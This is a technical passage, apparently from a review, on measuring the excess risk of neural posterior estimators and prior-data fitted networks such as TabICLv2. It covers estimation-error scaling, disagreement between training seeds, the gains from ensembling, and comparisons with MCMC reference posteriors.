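If the best predictor has a formula, a researcher can measure the excess risk directly. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues tested their method on ten observations drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown $\theta$. The prior was a Pareto distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^{-5}$ for $\theta \ge 1$. Each observation multiplies this density by $1/\theta$ and rules out any $\theta$ smaller than itself. The posterior is therefore proportional to $\theta^{-15}$ above $b$, where $b$ is the largest observation or 1, whichever is greater. Under absolute error the best estimate is the posterior median,

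$$2^{1/14}\, b \approx 1.05\, b.$$

A network was trained on a million simulated parameters, with one dataset of ten observations for each. It averages learned features over the observations, so it had to approximate a maximum using averages. On 30,000 datasets simulated with $\theta = 4/3$, its estimates had almost the same distribution as those from the formula. An estimator that treats each observation separately and averages the ten results was clearly biased, with a mean estimate of about 1.20.

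This test could be stricter, because two estimators can have the same distribution and still differ on individual datasets. It also covers only one parameter value, in a well-sampled part of the prior, so it would miss a large error at parameters above 5, which make up only 0.16% of those simulated. A stricter test would draw new parameters from the whole prior and subtract the formula's loss from the network's loss on the same datasets. Under squared loss, researchers can leave out the labels and average the squared distance between the network's output and the formula's. In the running example, 1,000 observations are then enough to measure an excess risk of 0.005 to within about 0.0002.

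Even without a formula, the exact answer can be computed if the prior is simple enough. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer to estimate many parameters at once when their distribution is unknown. To check the transformer, the paper limited the possible distributions to 2, 5 or 10, so that a computer could average over them exactly. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator was small compared with the exact estimator's regret, which is the loss from not knowing the true distribution. But the paper deliberately picked distributions with a large regret, which makes the relative distance look smaller.

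*SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) trained networks to predict which columns of a table influence the label, and found that their probabilities were close to a posterior computed by listing every possible set of columns. With a larger network, the detection rate for columns that influence the label only in combination with others rose from 0.36 to 0.52. That gain could come from a lower approximation error, but a larger network may also be easier to train.

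### Training a network on synthetic tables

Luo's network is a variant of the prior-data fitted network, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, the only requirement is a program that can generate random tables. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random task from the prior, meaning a rule that generates rows and their labels.
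2. Generate a table from the task and hide the labels of some rows.
3. Give the network the labelled rows (the context) and the inputs of the other rows, and let it return a distribution for each hidden label.
4. Compute the log loss on the hidden labels, update the weights and move on to a new table.

This is simulation-on-the-fly, with a table as the observation and a hidden label as the unknown. Müller and colleagues show that the excess risk is again an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the posterior predictive distribution to the network's output. For numerical labels, the network outputs a histogram. With enough bars, a histogram can approximate any continuous density, so the output family adds little approximation error.

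They tested the method on Gaussian processes with known settings, for which the exact answer has a formula. On tables of up to 2,000 rows, the network's loss came very close to the exact loss, and it came closer as the number of training tables grew. For more complicated priors, they had to compare the network with approximate methods. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that the sampling algorithm in earlier comparisons did worse than the network, so it cannot be used to measure the network's excess risk.

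*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) derives how fast the estimation error should fall. With a fixed number of weights and $M$ training tables, the weights with the lowest empirical risk differ from the best weights by about $1/\sqrt M$. The risk is flat at its minimum, so an error in the weights raises the risk roughly in proportion to the square of that error, and the estimation error falls as $1/M$. The slope in the running example behaves the same way.

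Nagler calls this an idealization, because large networks of this kind usually train in a single epoch and never reach the minimum. The theory also assumes many more tables than weights. The networks in the following experiments have one to nine million weights, and those used to test estimation error trained on at most about 1.5 million tables, so the theory does not guarantee the $1/M$ rate for them.

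### Estimation error in tabular networks

Hülskamp and colleagues studied two architectures, TabICLv2 and nanoTabPFN. To make each training table, a program draws a random causal graph in which each node computes a function of other nodes. It then passes noise through the graph and uses some nodes as columns and one as the label. Each table had 1,024 rows, up to 100 columns and up to ten classes, and each training step used 64 tables.

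They estimate the estimation error by comparing networks trained on $M$ distinct tables with a reference network that trained on far more. If $u_M^{(k)}$ are the weights of network $k$ of $K$, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the log loss on a large set of new synthetic tables, the estimate is

$$\widehat{EE}(M) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K R_{\text{test}}\big(u_M^{(k)}\big) - R_{\text{test}}(u_{\text{ref}}).$$

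Four networks were trained for each value of $M$, with every run limited to 24,000 steps of 64 tables. The smaller $M$ is, the more often training reuses each table. A full run on 10,000 tables uses each one about 150 times, while the reference, with 1.5 million tables, uses almost every table once.

The estimate fell steadily over the whole range, by a factor of 30 to 50. The fitted curves were proportional to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.86 and 1.14 depending on the architecture and size, which agrees with the $1/M$ rate.

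The approximation error cancels in the subtraction because all the networks have the same architecture. The optimization error cancels only if it is the same for every $M$. With a fixed number of steps, the estimate measures the gap between reusing data and training on nearly fresh data, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the bootstrap error. Early stopping, which these runs used, can make this gap smaller than the estimation error.

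The reference also has its own excess risk, which the subtraction removes from the estimate. In the running example, with a constant step size of 0.01 in every run, the estimate would approach zero as the number of pairs grew, but every network would still have an excess risk of at least about 0.005.

Hülskamp and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased because it uses the reference network in place of the best network. If the true error is exactly proportional to $1/M$ and the reference uses 1.5 million tables, the estimate is 0.7% too low at 10,000 tables and a third too low at 500,000. A line through those two points on a log-log plot would give an exponent of 1.10 instead of 1, so fitted exponents slightly above 1 are to be expected.

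### Disagreement between seeds

Networks that differ only in their random seed and training tables generally give different predictions. Write $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for their predictions on the same input, $\bar q$ for the average of these distributions and $p$ for the exact posterior predictive distribution. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log \bar q(y) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \log q_k(y)\Big]}_{\text{removable}}.$$

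The identity holds because the terms in $\log p$ cancel. The removable part cannot be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and it is zero only if all the networks give the same prediction. After averaging over inputs, the left side is the networks' average excess risk, and the removable part is the amount by which averaging their predictions lowers the log loss. Researchers can therefore estimate the removable part on synthetic tables without knowing $p$.

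Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.7 and there are two networks. The errors are in nats:

| Predictions | Average error | Shared | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.019 |

Low disagreement between two networks does not prove that their excess risk is low, because both can be wrong in the same way. The networks that Charton and Kempe trained on fresh multiplication problems all gave the same constant answer, so they would have had almost no removable error but about 4.2 nats of shared error.

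Hülskamp and colleagues measured disagreement on real tables as the share of rows for which two networks predict different classes. This share fell quickly as the number of training tables grew to about 10,000, then flattened. From there to the largest training sets, TabICLv2's rate declined only slightly, from 9.1% to 7.6%, while nanoTabPFN's dropped from 6.7% to 3.7%. The latter decline is substantial, but the estimation error fell much faster. A second measure, which also includes differences in the probabilities when the predicted class is the same, fell by at most a factor of three. The pattern was the same on synthetic test tables.

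The size of the network mattered too, but only a little. The table shows the results for TabICLv2 with 1,000 context rows on real tables. The last column is the improvement in log predictive density, the average log probability of the correct label, from averaging several networks:

| Weights | Disagreement, real tables | Disagreement, synthetic tables | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 7.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
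| 2 million | 7.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| 7.5 million | 6.7% | not reported | 2.7% |
| 9 million | 5.9% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

With six times as many weights, disagreement fell by about a fifth on real tables and about an eighth on synthetic tables. The synthetic figure is the better guide to excess risk, because disagreement on real tables also reflects how those tables differ from the training tables. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the largest networks could also train for more than twice as many steps as the smallest.

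### What averaging removes

The gains in the last column come from averaging eight networks, or four at the largest size. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging $K$ of them removes $1 - 1/K$ of the random part, which is 75% for four and 87.5% for eight. With eight networks, the gain at the largest size would probably have been about 2.0%.

Averaging also helped by 1.8 to 2.8% on tables with 10,000 context rows, about ten times as many as in training. At 1,000 rows, an average of networks of one size did about as well as a single network of the next size up.

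Hülskamp and colleagues also tried to get the same gain from a single training run by averaging over many weight settings close to one trained network. One method improved predictions by 0.2 to 2.5% at 1,000 rows, with smaller gains for larger networks, but did not help at 10,000 rows. Another method, which started from each of the separately trained networks, added at most 0.42% to the gain from averaging them. If the separately trained networks differed only because the last gradient steps left them at different points around one minimum, averaging over nearby weights should have recovered most of the gain. Separate runs therefore appear to end in distinct solutions.

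The gain persisted in full-size TabICLv2 networks, which have 27.5 million weights. Eight of these trained in three stages, each with larger tables than the last. On 170 real classification datasets, averaging improved the predictive density by 0.8% after every stage. On the datasets with more than 10,240 context rows, the average network improved by 6.0% between the first and last stages. The gain from averaging stayed between 0.7 and 0.9% on those datasets, so further training did not make the networks more alike.

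On another benchmark, the averaged predictions of the eight networks reached an Elo rating (a score from pairwise comparisons, as in chess) of 1,552, while the single networks scored between 1,460 and 1,514. The official TabICLv2 network, which had trained for 3.6 times as many steps, scored 1,575. Training the eight in parallel takes about 37% of the official run's time but about three times as much total GPU time, and each prediction takes eight times as much computation.

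### Comparison with a sampled posterior

Detecting the shared error requires a reference for the exact answer. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from a posterior by a long random walk, can supply one if the likelihood can be computed. This is not possible for the causal graphs that generate the usual training tables, because they have hidden nodes and a varying number of parameters.

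Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept the realistic columns in one version of their test, used normally distributed columns in another, and generated the labels in both with a small neural network. This network had four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons, and random weights from a standard normal distribution. They trained new TabICLv2 networks on such tables and computed references for 512 test tasks per layer width, with 4 to 4,096 context rows. Each reference combined 24 random walks of 60,000 steps. Adding walks beyond about 12 made little difference.

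The trained networks were only slightly worse than the reference at all context sizes. They were least accurate at the sizes that were rare in training, which were small contexts when training used all sizes equally often and large contexts when it favoured small ones.

To check that the difference was not just noise in the reference, the paper compared the network's divergence from the reference with a single random walk's. The network's divergence was 1.7 times as large with 64 context rows and 5.5 times as large with 4,096. Most of the measured difference at large contexts is therefore the network's error. The paper could not separate this error from noise in the reference on individual inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the walks also differ most from one another.

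For numerical labels with little noise and the largest contexts, the reference's predictions were too wide and the network did better, so the comparison understates the network's error there. Rödder and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when their best network sometimes appeared to have a lower risk than the Bayes estimator. They suggest that numerical errors in the sampling algorithm may be responsible.

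### Optimization or approximation

Since the estimation error falls at the expected rate while disagreement persists, Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the remaining error is consistent with optimization error, possibly combined with some approximation error. Their experiments cannot measure how much of each there is. Training may stop at networks that are worse than the best one in the class, which is optimization error. But if no network in the class matches the posterior predictive distribution, several networks can be equally good and make mistakes on different inputs, so they would still disagree even if every run found a global minimum.

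The pattern in the comparison with the sampled posterior is ambiguous in the same way. A network that is too small will be inaccurate on some tables, and training with log loss leads to those errors falling on rare table sizes. A network that is large enough may also be inaccurate on those sizes, because few gradient steps included them.

A longer run can show that some of the error is not approximation error. The official TabICLv2 network has nearly the same architecture as the eight full-size networks, and its higher rating after more steps suggests that they had not reached the limit of their class. But a longer run on fresh tables also uses more distinct tables, so this comparison cannot separate optimization error from estimation error. To separate them, a researcher could continue training on a stored set of tables with smaller steps and measure the loss on new ones. If the loss falls,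 the earlier run had not made full use of the tables it already had.
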